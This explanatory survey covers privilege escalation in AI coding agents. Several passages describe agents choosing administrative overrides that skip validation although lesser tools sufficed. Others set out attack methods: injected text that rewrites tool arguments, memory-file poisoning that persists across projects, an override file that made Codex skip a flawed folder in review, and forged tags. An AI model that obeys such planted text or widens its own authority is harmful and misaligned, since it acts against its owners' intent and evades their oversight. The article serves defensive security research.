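# Privilege escalation across layers of AI agent systems

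## What is an AI agent built from, and where does its authority come from?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. A chatbot returns text to a person. An agent can also read files, query databases, send messages and run commands, often many times before it reports back. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it perceives input from its environment, keeps state between turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or other agents.

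Authority is what a person or program can make a system do, and privilege escalation means gaining authority that the system's owner did not mean to grant. In conventional software, an attacker usually needs a bug in a program that has more rights than they do. With an agent, an attacker who can only place text where the model will read it, such as in a web page or a bug report, can sometimes get the agent to use its own rights on their behalf. Small weaknesses in the surrounding software can then let the attacker run a command on a real machine.

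### One request, start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine, works internally. Suppose a developer asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

The software around the model, called the harness, combines the developer's request with other text to form the model's context. Codex starts with general instructions, which a settings file on the user's machine can replace, and definitions of the available tools. It adds a message describing the sandbox (a restricted environment meant to limit what a running command can reach) and when to ask the user for permission. It then adds any standing instructions, which it gathers from several sources, and the name of the current working directory, followed by the request itself. Each message has a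 role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest priority to lowest) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

The model takes in all this and produces text, either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model first calls the shell tool, which runs typed commands, to get the contents of the README. At this point the model has only written a request, and nothing has happened to the file.

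The harness now checks the request against its approval policy, the stored rules for which actions can run without a person's approval. It then carries out the request, refuses it, or pauses for approval. If the tool is built into the harness, the harness starts a process on the machine. If another program provides the tool, the harness sends that program a message and waits for the reply. After the command runs on its host, the harness appends the output to the context and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

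After the first cycle, the model's context contains both the developer's request and the text of the README, which the developer may never have read, let alone written. Chu observes that agents typically add tool outputs to the context without explicitly marking how far to trust them.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts that have different privileges or deserve different degrees of trust. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every tool call crosses one. It recommends the precautions that engineers already apply to requests between computers, which are to authenticate the caller, validate the arguments and limit the effect. The same work points out that these precautions fall short because they cover one call at a time, while tools that are harmless separately can do harm together. For example, an agent that has one tool for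 reading files and another for sending e-mail can mail out a private file.

### The Model Context Protocol

Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects language-model applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, *MCP-38*, 2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official specification, defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that the person uses. It runs clients, each connected to exactly one server, which is a program that offers tools. The host keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and handles consent, while a server should receive only the context it needs.

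A server describes each tool with a name, a plain-language description and a schema, a formal list of the inputs the tool expects. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls the design "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke tools based on its own reading of the situation. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The protocol also mandates no particular user interface, so this safeguard exists only where an application's developers have built it. The agent's sandbox may not cover these tools either. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

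### Six layers, six questions

The agent stack is the model together with all the software between it and the systems it acts on. It helps to divide the software into layers, each with its own kind of trust decision.

| Layer | Question it answers | Example in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Which settings and instructions apply? | Loading the file that sets the approval policy |
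| Transport | Who sent this message? | A tool server checking the sender of a request |
| Schema | Which tools may the model call, and with which arguments? | A tool's name, description and list of inputs |
| Serialization | How does stored data turn back into objects? | Rebuilding a saved conversation so that work can resume |
| Network | Which machines can reach which? | The address on which a tool server listens |
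| Execution | What may run, and where? | Command filters and the sandbox |

Serialization, probably the least familiar of these, converts the objects a running program holds in memory into text or bytes so that the program can save or send them. The program that later rebuilds the objects relies on the stored form being what it appears to be.

The transport and network layers are easy to confuse because both concern messages arriving from elsewhere. Two rules for servers in the transport specification of Model Context Protocol (2026) show the difference. A server that runs on the user's own machine should listen only on localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself. This is a network rule, because it prevents other machines from connecting. A server must also check the Origin header, the part of a web request that identifies the site behind it. This is a transport rule, and it is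 needed because a stranger's web page, open in the user's browser, can cause requests to leave from the user's own machine, and these may reach localhost despite the network rule. Conversely, a server that the whole internet can reach may still be safe if it verifies every sender.

The Model Context Protocol stopped keeping sessions in its July 2026 release, and each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client identity is only a name and version number that the client supplies, so a server that needs to know who is calling must also check credentials with each request.

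The six layers are a convenience, and other writers divide the stack differently. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, list ten attack surfaces in a single open-source agent. Chu has seven layers, from the model's weights up to governance, and *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) has four, separated by the kind of evidence a tester needs at each. The counts differ largely because the lists serve different purposes. Real flaws can also span more than one layer. For example, a stored rule that lets a command run unseen is a configuration problem when the harness loads it and an execution problem when the command starts.

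Chu offers a formal argument for taking layers seriously. If a defence reads only the data of one layer, and an attacker's payload appears only in the data of another, the defence raises an alarm no more often than it would without an attack. The proof is short because the premises nearly state the conclusion, and it has little bearing on attacks that leave traces in several layers. But many deployed checks do read only one kind of data. For example, a filter that inspects tool results will not detect a poisoned settings file.

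### Where the authority sits

An AI agent's authority comes from four places outside the model. The model itself has no account or password and cannot act on the machine directly.

The user's account is the broadest source of an agent's authority. An agent on a personal computer normally runs as the person who started it and can open whatever that person can open. Access tokens, which are strings that a remote service accepts as proof of permission, extend the agent's reach to other systems. Many tokens work for anyone who holds a copy. Operating-system rights determine which files a running process may change on the host, whether it may open network connections, and whether it may start other programs, and a sandbox narrows those rights.

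The approval policy determines whether a person sees an action before it happens, but does not itself give access to files or services. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted malicious material in the working environments of 23 coding tasks and ran six widely used harnesses on them with the same underlying model. Switching on automatic approval raised the share of trials in which the attack took effect from 29.2% to 95.6%. It also raised the share of legitimate tasks that the agents finished, which partly explains why people switch it on. Every environment contained an attack, so the figures measure how well the harnesses resist attacks, not how often users encounter them. Across 40 harnesses, Zhu and colleagues also found that about half of the security mechanisms they could confirm were opt-in.

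*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and thus the unit of accountability. Here, a principal in an agent stack is any person or program on whose behalf an action takes place. Chu ranks the usual sources of instructions from most to least trusted as developer, operator, user and environment, which includes everything that tools return. In Chu's view, most agents get this order wrong in practice by treating material from the environment as highly trusted.

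Saltzer and Schroeder also gave the principle of least privilege its standard form, which is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a privilege is misused. It is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows in advance what the job will require. A request to fix a failing test might need one file or many, and perhaps a download, so it is tempting to grant everything at the start. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result: once installed, coding agents inherit the user's access to files, credentials and the network, and then read text from strangers. Authority that a program holds at all times, regardless of who requested the action, is called ambient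 authority.

Another principle in the 1975 paper is that every access to every object must be checked, and that proposals to save time by remembering an earlier result should be treated sceptically. An "always allow" entry in an approval policy is one such remembered result.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with ambient authority through a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file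 gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy because it used its own right to overwrite that file on behalf of a customer who had no such right. Hardy says this happened because the compiler ran with authority from two sources and "had no way to keep them apart."

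Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write output files in its home directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put them there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. Under this scheme, the customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and would not have had one. The same distinction between identifying something and having permission to use it appears in MCP's guidance on the identifiers that a server issues to keep track of stored state. The guidance says that such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and that a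 server which authenticates its callers should check their authorization on every use.

Hegelich and colleagues apply the confused deputy problem to AI agents. In their account, the agent is a deputy that takes instructions from both the person who installed it and whichever file or tool description it last retrieved.

### Prompt injection

The second master gives its orders through prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads that the model treats as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate. The name recalls SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop that attack by sending the command and the data to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL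 injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. Engineers can label some text as data, or train a model to give instructions priority, but the underlying technology does not inherently distinguish between the two. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC suggests regarding the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". If anything, the model is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler, which at least received the file name in a slot meant for file names. The roles that Codex attaches to messages are useful hints about priority, but no mechanism inside the model guarantees that it will follow them.

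In an agent, the model's output "is itself a control signal", as Suwansathit and colleagues put it, because a tool call makes the software run a command, change a file or send a message. In a traditional application, the code determines the behaviour, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to find mistakes in how it handles input. Shen and colleagues add that under MCP the model chooses its tools by reading free-text descriptions, so a person who controls any text the model reads can influence its actions without changing the code. The model may ignore the planted text, and the harness may refuse the resulting tool call. If neither happens, the person who planted the text is directing the use of permissions they do not have.

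## How do minor weaknesses add up to full control?

An agent often already holds the rights that an attack uses, so it can be hard to say when the attack has escalated privileges. Two papers from 2026 give different answers, and it helps to settle this question before asking how small weaknesses combine.

### Two definitions of escalation

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that every user request q has a minimal set of actions, T(q), that would fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action outside T(q). Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, together with their arguments. This definition applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to each action.

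Including the arguments matters because an attacker can change them without changing the planned sequence of tool calls. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent whose owner asked it to give a daughter access to the house, adding that her ID was in a recent message. The agent ran under CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls from the user's request alone. It correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that replaced her ID with another, so the agent let in a stranger. The agent followed its plan, but the wrong ID put the call to grant access outside the minimal set.

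Chu is concerned with sequences. In Chu's terms, "semantic privilege escalation" occurs when an agent makes a series of calls, each of them authorized, whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope of the authorization. It requires no software vulnerability. The smart-home case fits this definition less neatly, because the harm comes from one call and not from a combination. (A third definition, in *When Context Gets Root* (2026), requires no action at all: escalation happens once a harness presents text at a higher instruction level than the one it came from.)

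The two main definitions differ on actions that are unnecessary but harmless. Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake in the README, and the agent also opens the licence file. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, this is an escalation because the correction did not require it. Ji and colleagues avoid this awkward result by assuming that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them, but that assumption limits the scope of their study without changing the definition. Under Chu's definition, this is not an escalation because opening a licence file does not exceed anyone's intentions.

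The case for Chu's definition seems weaker when the unnecessary action involves more power. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes an agent that had to change a rate limit for an inventory service in a staging environment, where developers try out changes before release. It first called an administrative override that skips validation and the normal change procedure, although several less privileged tools could have done the job. In another case, a small model called Qwen3-4B tried a standard tool for enrolling a student, met a temporary service error and switched to an administrative interface that bypasses the institution's rules. Neither case required an attacker. Both are escalations under the strict definition. Under Chu's, that depends on whether the "intended scope" covers the means as well as the result, which the definition doesn't specify.

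Vague requests cause trouble for both versions. If someone tells an agent to "tidy up this project", there is no single minimal set of actions, and reasonable people would disagree about whether deleting old test data falls within the intended scope. Ji and colleagues admit that the minimal set is often unknown in advance. Chu's version has a practical advantage because the owner can write down part of the intended scope before any request arrives, whereas nobody can list the minimal actions for a request that hasn't been made. One of Chu's examples is a rule that the agent must never send e-mail to anyone outside the user's contact list.

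The last hard case is a chain that needs no software bug. In Chu's example, a customer attaches a PDF to a help-desk ticket. Microscopic text in the PDF instructs the agent to remember to approve this customer's future refunds above $500 without verification, and the agent saves this in its long-term memory. Six weeks later, while handling a new refund ticket, the agent retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund, and the logs of each session look routine.

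Chu's definition covers this case directly, but Ji and colleagues' definition has trouble with it. The request in the second session is for a refund, and issuing the refund is exactly what that request requires. The agent's mistake was to skip a check, and an action it never took cannot lie outside the minimal set. Ji and colleagues list malicious users among their attackers, so they presumably want the limit to be set by someone else's wishes, not the attacker's.

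The owner's intentions are the natural standard for judging what counts as escalation. If escalation means gaining authority that the system's owner did not mean to grant, the refund counts, since no owner means to let customers approve their own refunds. The licence file does not count, and whether the administrative override counts depends on the owner's rules about when to use it. This definition does not make vague requests any clearer, but it does establish whose intentions matter.

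### Capabilities and rules

In a simple model of an attack chain, the attacker holds a set of capabilities, meaning things the attacker can do (not unforgeable tokens, as in Hardy's use of the word). Each weakness is a rule of the form "anyone who holds these capabilities can obtain that one".

The analyst starts with the set of capabilities the attacker already has, which may include only the ability to place text where the model will read it. The analyst looks for rules whose requirements the set meets, adds the capabilities they yield, and looks again, because each addition may satisfy further rules. When a pass adds nothing, the set contains everything the attacker can reach. If it includes running a command on the host, a chain of steps leads there from the attacker's starting capabilities.

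A rule works only when all its requirements are met, but when several rules yield the same capability, only one of them has to work. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) uses the same distinction for conventional networks. An attack graph is a diagram, which software can generate from a description of the network, of the steps open to an attacker and the privileges they lead to. In the paper's graphs, an attacker can take a step only after gaining every privilege that points to it, but can gain a privilege through any one of the steps that point to it.

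In this model, a weakness can look minor on its own because its requirement seems hard to meet. For example, a developer might reasonably accept the rule "anyone who holds a valid token can change the approval policy", since only trusted people are supposed to have tokens. That judgement fails when a flaw in another component, perhaps one that a different company maintains, lets untrusted people get tokens.

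The basic model makes two simplifications. It assumes that the attacker never loses a capability, so the order in which the analyst applies the rules does not affect the result. In practice, attackers can lose capabilities when tokens expire or people notice changed settings. The model also assumes that the attacker can certainly exploit every weakness. Homer and colleagues criticize attack graphs in general for showing what is possible but not what is likely, and they add probabilities to address this.

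### An invented example with two routes

The agent, flaws and probabilities in this example are invented. A coding agent reads public bug reports. It has one tool that fetches web pages and another that writes files, and its settings service accepts changes from anyone who presents the right token. An attacker who can post a bug report wants to run a command on the developer's machine.

| Step | What it requires | What it yields | Layer | Chance |
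|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text sets a URL argument | Text in front of the model | Control over where the fetching tool sends a request | Schema | 0.5 |
| The token leaks | Control over the request's destination | The token, which the tool attaches to its requests | Network | 0.9 |
| The token changes the approval policy | The token | A policy that lets commands run unseen | Transport | 0.9 |
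| Injected text writes a settings file | Text in front of the model | Control over the file's contents | Schema | 0.3 |
| The file changes the approval policy | Control over the file's contents | A policy that lets commands run unseen | Configuration | 0.8 |
| A command runs | The changed policy and text in front of the model | A command on the host | Execution | 0.9 |

Each figure is the chance that the step succeeds if the attacker already has what it requires. Route A, through the token, has a 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645 chance of success. Route B, through the settings file, has a 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 chance. Three of Route A's four steps work nine times in ten, but its overall chance is much lower because every additional step is another chance to fail.

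An attacker can try both routes, but both end in the same step, running a command on the host. If something on the host blocks that command, it does so no matter how the policy was changed. Treating the routes as independent would put the chance that at least one succeeds at 1 − (1 − 0.3645) × (1 − 0.216), or about 0.502, but that calculation wrongly gives the command two separate chances to run.

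The correct method starts with the probability that the attacker changes the policy. Route A achieves this with probability 0.405 and Route B with probability 0.24, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.595 × 0.76 = 0.5478. The command then runs with probability 0.9, which gives an overall probability of 0.5478 × 0.9 = 0.493.

The error is small here because there are only two routes and the step they share usually works, but it can be much larger. Homer and colleagues give an example in which the attacker must first succeed with one exploit and can then use any of five others to reach the goal. Each of the six exploits has a 0.5 chance of success. The attacker's chance of reaching the goal is 0.48, but treating the five paths as independent gives 0.76. In the attack graphs they generated from production systems, paths were rarely independent.

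The calculation behind 0.493 still treats the two routes as more independent than is plausible. Both begin with the same model obeying injected text, and a model that resists one injection may well resist the other. At the extreme, the settings-file injection might succeed only when the URL injection would have succeeded too, which would lower the total to about 0.406. Homer and colleagues add elements to their model to account for such hidden correlations. They also describe true probabilities of exploitation as virtually impossible to obtain, so numbers like these are more useful for comparing fixes than for predicting attacks.

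| Fix | Chance that the attacker still runs a command |
|---|---|
| None | 0.493 |
| Stop the write to the settings file | 0.365 |
| Halve the chance that the token leaks | 0.355 |
| Halve the chance that the command runs | 0.247 |
| Stop the token leak | 0.216 |
| Stop the token leak and the write to the settings file | 0 |
| Stop the command | 0 |

A cut is a set of steps whose removal leaves an attacker no route to the goal. The command step is a cut by itself. Each of the other smallest cuts combines a step from one route (setting the URL argument, leaking the token or using the token on the policy) with a step from the other (writing the settings file or loading it), which makes six pairs.

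Fixing the token leak alone does not block every path to full control, because an attacker who switched to the settings file would still succeed about one time in five. A team that tested the fix by repeating the original attack would see that attack fail and might reasonably conclude that the problem was solved.

In the table, blocking the shared step reduces the attacker's chance of running a command to zero, but the attacker still obtains the token with probability 0.45 and might use it to read private data instead. Also, a coding agent exists partly to run commands, so its developers can seldom remove the step and usually have to make it less likely to go wrong. Halving the attacker's chance of success at this step lowers the total to 0.247, a bigger improvement than halving the chance of a token leak, because both routes depend on the step.

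### Why scoring each flaw separately can understate a chain

Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide what to fix first. It rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage would follow. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, states that the system rates individual vulnerabilities and warns that the base score measures severity, which is not enough to assess risk.

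The flaws in the invented example would look less serious scored one at a time than as a chain, partly because a flaw scores lower when it is harder to exploit. Changing the approval policy requires a token, so an analyst would mark that flaw as one that only a privileged person can exploit. In the chain, the leak has already supplied the token. The final step might get no score at all, since a harness that runs commands without asking is working as designed when its policy is set that way.

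The other reason is that the score counts only the damage an analyst can reasonably assume will follow from the flaw. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), for version 3.1, gives the example of a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. The analyst should record only a loss of confidentiality, because the attacker may have nowhere to use the password. The score is 7.5. If the same password leaks to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, the analyst can assume full control, and the score is 7.8 even though fewer people can exploit the flaw. This rule is sensible for a single flaw, since an analyst who was free to imagine later steps could justify almost any score. Under it, the score for the token leak in Route A leaves out both the policy change and the command.

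FIRST does offer guidance on scoring chains of flaws, though it isn't formally part of the system. The analyst combines the easiest conditions for exploitation with the greatest damage. In FIRST's example, one flaw does serious damage but requires a local account. Another lets a stranger run code remotely, with limited effects, if a user takes some action. The second flaw provides the local access the first needs, so the analyst scores the pair as a remote attack with serious damage. By the same reasoning, Route A would combine the ease of posting a bug report with the damage from running a command. But the analyst has to know that the flaws connect, and the people who score a web-fetching tool may never have seen the settings service.

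*Thinking in Graphs* (2026), a paper on AI agents that test systems for weaknesses, includes the path in the score. It starts with the flaw's own CVSS score and adds 2.0 if the lowest-weight path from the flaw reaches a "crown jewel" (an especially valuable target), plus 0.6 for each high-risk step on the path and 0.3 for each medium-risk one. A total of at least 9.0 is critical. If the token leak had a medium score of 6.0, and the policy change and the command were both high-risk steps, the chain score would be 6.0 + 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 9.2. Only confirmed findings count, so speculative flaws can't inflate the result.

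This corrects the understatement, but the score is not a probability. Each additional high-risk step raises it by 0.6, even though each additional step in the two-route example made success less likely. The paper calls its constants a policy choice.

Scoring flaws separately can also overstate risk. Homer and colleagues point out that a high-scoring flaw may be hard for an attacker to reach, and that neither counting flaws nor adding up their scores measures the security of a whole network.

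### How common are chains in published flaws?

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on real software. The researchers collected 295 security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in software packages, from the database of the code-hosting site GitHub. All date from January 2025 to January 2026 and mention components related to language models. About four-fifths already had a fix when collected.

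Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding error specific to language models. The most common errors were code injection (24 occurrences), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22).

They then drew a random sample of 100 advisories, leaving out packages that had little to do with language models. Two of them independently labelled each advisory using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security foundation. They agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76) and settled their differences by discussion.

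Sixty-three advisories received one label and 37 received several. The most common label was supply chain (a risk from outside components), with 44 advisories. Excessive agency (a model having more permissions or autonomy than it should) had 20, and prompt injection had 18. Supply chain and excessive agency appeared together 12 times. Prompt injection appeared 10 times with excessive agency and 10 times with improper output handling (using a model's output without checking it). Seven advisories were labeled with prompt injection, excessive agency and improper output handling.

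The 37 may not all be chains, although Shifat and colleagues write of "recurring architectural chains". One advisory they describe does involve a sequence in which text from an attacker influences a tool's arguments, the software fails to constrain them, and they reach a component that runs commands. But the labels record which kinds of risk the annotators saw in an advisory, and several can describe different aspects of a single defect. In this case, proper checking of the arguments might remove all the labelled risks at once. A pair of labels does not show which risk comes first or whether one makes the other possible. The researchers read advisories and did not run attacks, so their study cannot show that anyone has carried out the whole sequence on a working system.

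The figure could also underestimate how many flaws take part in chains. An advisory typically describes a flaw in one package. If the web-fetching tool and the settings service in the invented example were separate products, each might have its own advisory with a single label, and neither advisory would mention the other. According to *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023), a paper on combining CVSS scores, existing databases offer no straightforward way to work out the relationships between vulnerabilities, and it is not always obvious whether an attacker can chain two of them. To demonstrate a chain, a tester has to show, on one installation with particular versions and settings, that each step produces the capability the next one uses.

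## How can untrusted text become trusted instructions or settings?

A harness loads some files as standing instructions for the model, reads others as settings for its own behaviour, and passes all other text to the model as material to work on. An attacker who can only post a bug report or publish a web page starts with text of the last kind. They gain much more power if the agent copies that text into an instruction or settings file, as it did in Route B of the invented example.

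### What a harness loads, and when

OpenAI's interface has five message roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The assistant role marks the model's own earlier output, and the tool role, which ranks lowest, marks whatever a tool returned. Vendors train their models to follow the higher role when instructions conflict and to distrust risky requests that arrive in a low one. According to *When Context Gets Root*, OpenAI's published rules give tool output no authority to instruct the model by default. Anthropic and Google offer fewer roles and do not publish an equally explicit ranking, so comparing vendors requires some interpretation.

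*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines how 12 harnesses fill the model's context: Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi CLI, Aider, OpenCode, Cline, Goose, Pi-mono, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Most of the material comes from a few kinds of source, though the details differ between harnesses.

| Source | What it holds | When the harness usually loads it |
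|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Standing instructions and preferences, in plain text | At launch, and in some harnesses on opening a folder |
| Skill | Guidance for one kind of task | Name and description at launch, full text when the agent uses the skill |
| Settings file | Permissions, tool servers, commands that run automatically | At launch, though some changes take effect at once |
| Environment information | File names, recent commit messages, the date | At launch or during the session |
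| Tool output | Web pages, bug reports, the contents of ordinary files | When a tool returns it |

Memory files, skills and settings can be in the user's home directory, where they apply to every project, or in a project's folder, where they apply only to that project. The files in a project's folder are usually part of its repository, so anyone who copies a repository from the internet also gets whatever instructions and settings its owner included.

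Harnesses can give the same kind of file different ranks. A project's memory file arrives as a user message in Codex and Claude Code, but as a system message in Cline, Kimi CLI and Qwen Code. The rank may also change between versions. Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI 0.39 normally loaded its memory file as a system message, while *When Context Gets Root* tested version 0.50 and places the file at user level. Vendors often don't document these choices, so a developer who writes a memory file may not know how much weight the model will give it.

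### Escalation by role and by scope

Li and colleagues describe each source as a triple, S = (s, ρ, σ), where s is its content, ρ its role and σ its scope. Scope has three main levels: session < project < user. They define "context privilege escalation" as content from a source the attacker controls (source 1) later appearing, in the same or similar form, in a source with a higher role (ρ₁ < ρ₂) or a higher scope (σ₁ < σ₂).

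A web page that the agent fetches has the tool role and lasts for one session. If text on the page causes the agent to copy it into the project's memory file, the copy loads at every later launch in that project, with a higher rank than the page had.

Li and colleagues staged an attack that mainly widened the scope of untrusted instructions. A cautious user runs Gemini CLI in a sandbox to explore an unfamiliar repository, after checking the memory files in the obvious folders. Gemini CLI also searches subfolders, and it loads another memory file hidden among what look like build products. The file contains instructions for the model to save a note with a built-in memory tool, which can write to the user's home directory even when the sandbox is on. The note then loads in every project, even after the user deletes the repository.

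A user who lets an agent read one repository does not mean to let that repository's author instruct it in every other project. An author who does so by poisoning the agent's memory has gained authority that nobody intended to grant, which is a form of privilege escalation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) instead classes memory poisoning as a separate stage of attack, persistence, and reserves "privilege escalation" for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do things that its training or instructions forbid.

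Moving text into a more trusted role helps an attacker only if models treat the roles differently. *When Context Gets Root* reports tests of six coding agents against 13 malicious goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database. When the attacker's instructions stayed in a README, three known injection methods achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most 7 of the 13 on the most vulnerable agent, Gemini CLI. When the harness presented the attacker's task as a user message and commands ran without review, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on every agent.

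Those attacks mostly worked by getting one agent to hand the task to another. A stored goal or a scheduled task has the same effect within a single agent, because the harness saves the text and later sends it back as though the user had typed it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank, because the attacks were also worded differently. In addition, in a case the paper describes in detail, the first agent inspected the malicious program before refusing to run it, while the second ran it directly.

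### Sixteen attack vectors

Li and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker and argue that either can use every attack vector in their paper. The first controls outside content, such as a web page, a bug report or a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The second publishes a component that the victim's agent uses, such as a repository, an MCP server or a skill in OpenClaw's public registry. Neither starts with access to the victim's machine. Li and colleagues assume that the user, the harness's vendor and the model provider are honest, and that the operating system is secure.

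| Group | Vector | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Agent-specific memory files | The agent writes the attacker's text into a file that its harness loads at high rank |
| Sources | Memory search | The harness finds memory files in places the user would not check |
| Sources | Memory loading during work | Opening a folder loads the memory file inside it |
| Sources | Skill search paths | The agent writes a new skill where the harness looks for skills |
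| Sources | Skill discovery during work | Opening a downloaded folder adds its skills to the context |
| Sources | Environment information | File names or commit messages contain instructions |
| Sources | Imports | One line in a memory file pulls in other files, which can pull in more |
| Markup | Inserted tags | A false end tag makes the text after it look like part of the harness's own instructions |
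| Markup | Interpreted tags | The harness treats tags in the model's output as a tool call |
| Assembly logic | Memory file priority | An added file replaces the project's real instructions |
| Assembly logic | Skill folder priority | An empty folder hides the skills in lower-priority folders |
| Assembly logic | Duplicate skills | A skill with the same name displaces the original |
| Assembly logic | Self-modification | The agent edits its own settings |
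| Assembly logic | Inline actions | The harness acts on commands or instructions embedded in a skill or a code comment |
| Assembly logic | Refreshing | The harness reloads altered memory files during a session |
| Assembly logic | Unsandboxed built-in tools | A tool writes to memory outside the sandbox |

Markup attacks are possible because harnesses use tags to show where each piece of context came from. These tags are ordinary text, so anyone who can write a skill's description can include one in it.

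Several of the assembly vectors exploit features that are useful in normal work. Codex, for example, loads a memory file called AGENTS.md unless the folder also contains AGENTS.override.md, which it loads instead. Li and colleagues set up a project in which Codex reviewed pull requests automatically, and submitted a pull request containing a serious security flaw. It also added an override file with instructions not to inspect the folder that contained the flaw. Codex found nothing wrong and approved the change. When they submitted the same code without the override file, Codex reported the flaw.

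### Finding the sources automatically

Li and colleagues built the Context Risk Analyzer (CORA) to search for such weaknesses systematically. An AI agent first reads a harness's source code and lists everything that could enter the context, along with each item's expected role and scope. CORA then plants a random string in each source, runs the harness and intercepts its requests to the model. The string's position in the request shows the source's role. CORA determines scope by launching the harness twice in the same project and once in another folder, then checking which launches include the string.

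CORA identified 463 sources across the 12 harnesses. It set aside 161, mostly because an attacker could not put arbitrary text in them, and failed to build a working test for another 20. It confirmed the remaining 282, from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in OpenClaw. Of these, 183 entered the context with the system role, and only 30 with the tool role. Configuration files were the largest category, with 97 sources. To check CORA's results, the researchers spent 40 hours listing the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand. CORA had found 28 of the 30 in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI, with one false alarm.

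Li and colleagues describe the 282 as vulnerable sources, but this part of the test shows only that text placed there reaches the model, not that an outsider can place it there. In a further test that comes closer to an attack, CORA paired the sources so that each pair led from a lower role or scope to a higher one, giving 1,761 possible paths. For each path, it planted an instruction in the lower source and let the agent run, then removed the original and restarted the agent with an unrelated request. With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction reached the higher source and loaded on 1,315 paths, and the agent obeyed it on 1,034.

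The results depend on the model. On Claude Code's 51 paths, GPT-5.4 mini followed the copied instruction on 49 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 31. Li and colleagues regard the number of confirmed paths as a lower bound, because CORA used a simple template and a skilled attacker could write something more persuasive. However, the instruction asked for something harmless, such as adding a greeting to the reply, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft. CORA also planted the first instruction itself, which a real attacker would still have to find a way to do.

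The researchers reported their findings to all 12 vendors or maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions to mitigate the threats. Li and colleagues also want each vendor to publish a manifest of everything its harness loads, with each item's role and scope.

### Agents that can switch off their own approvals

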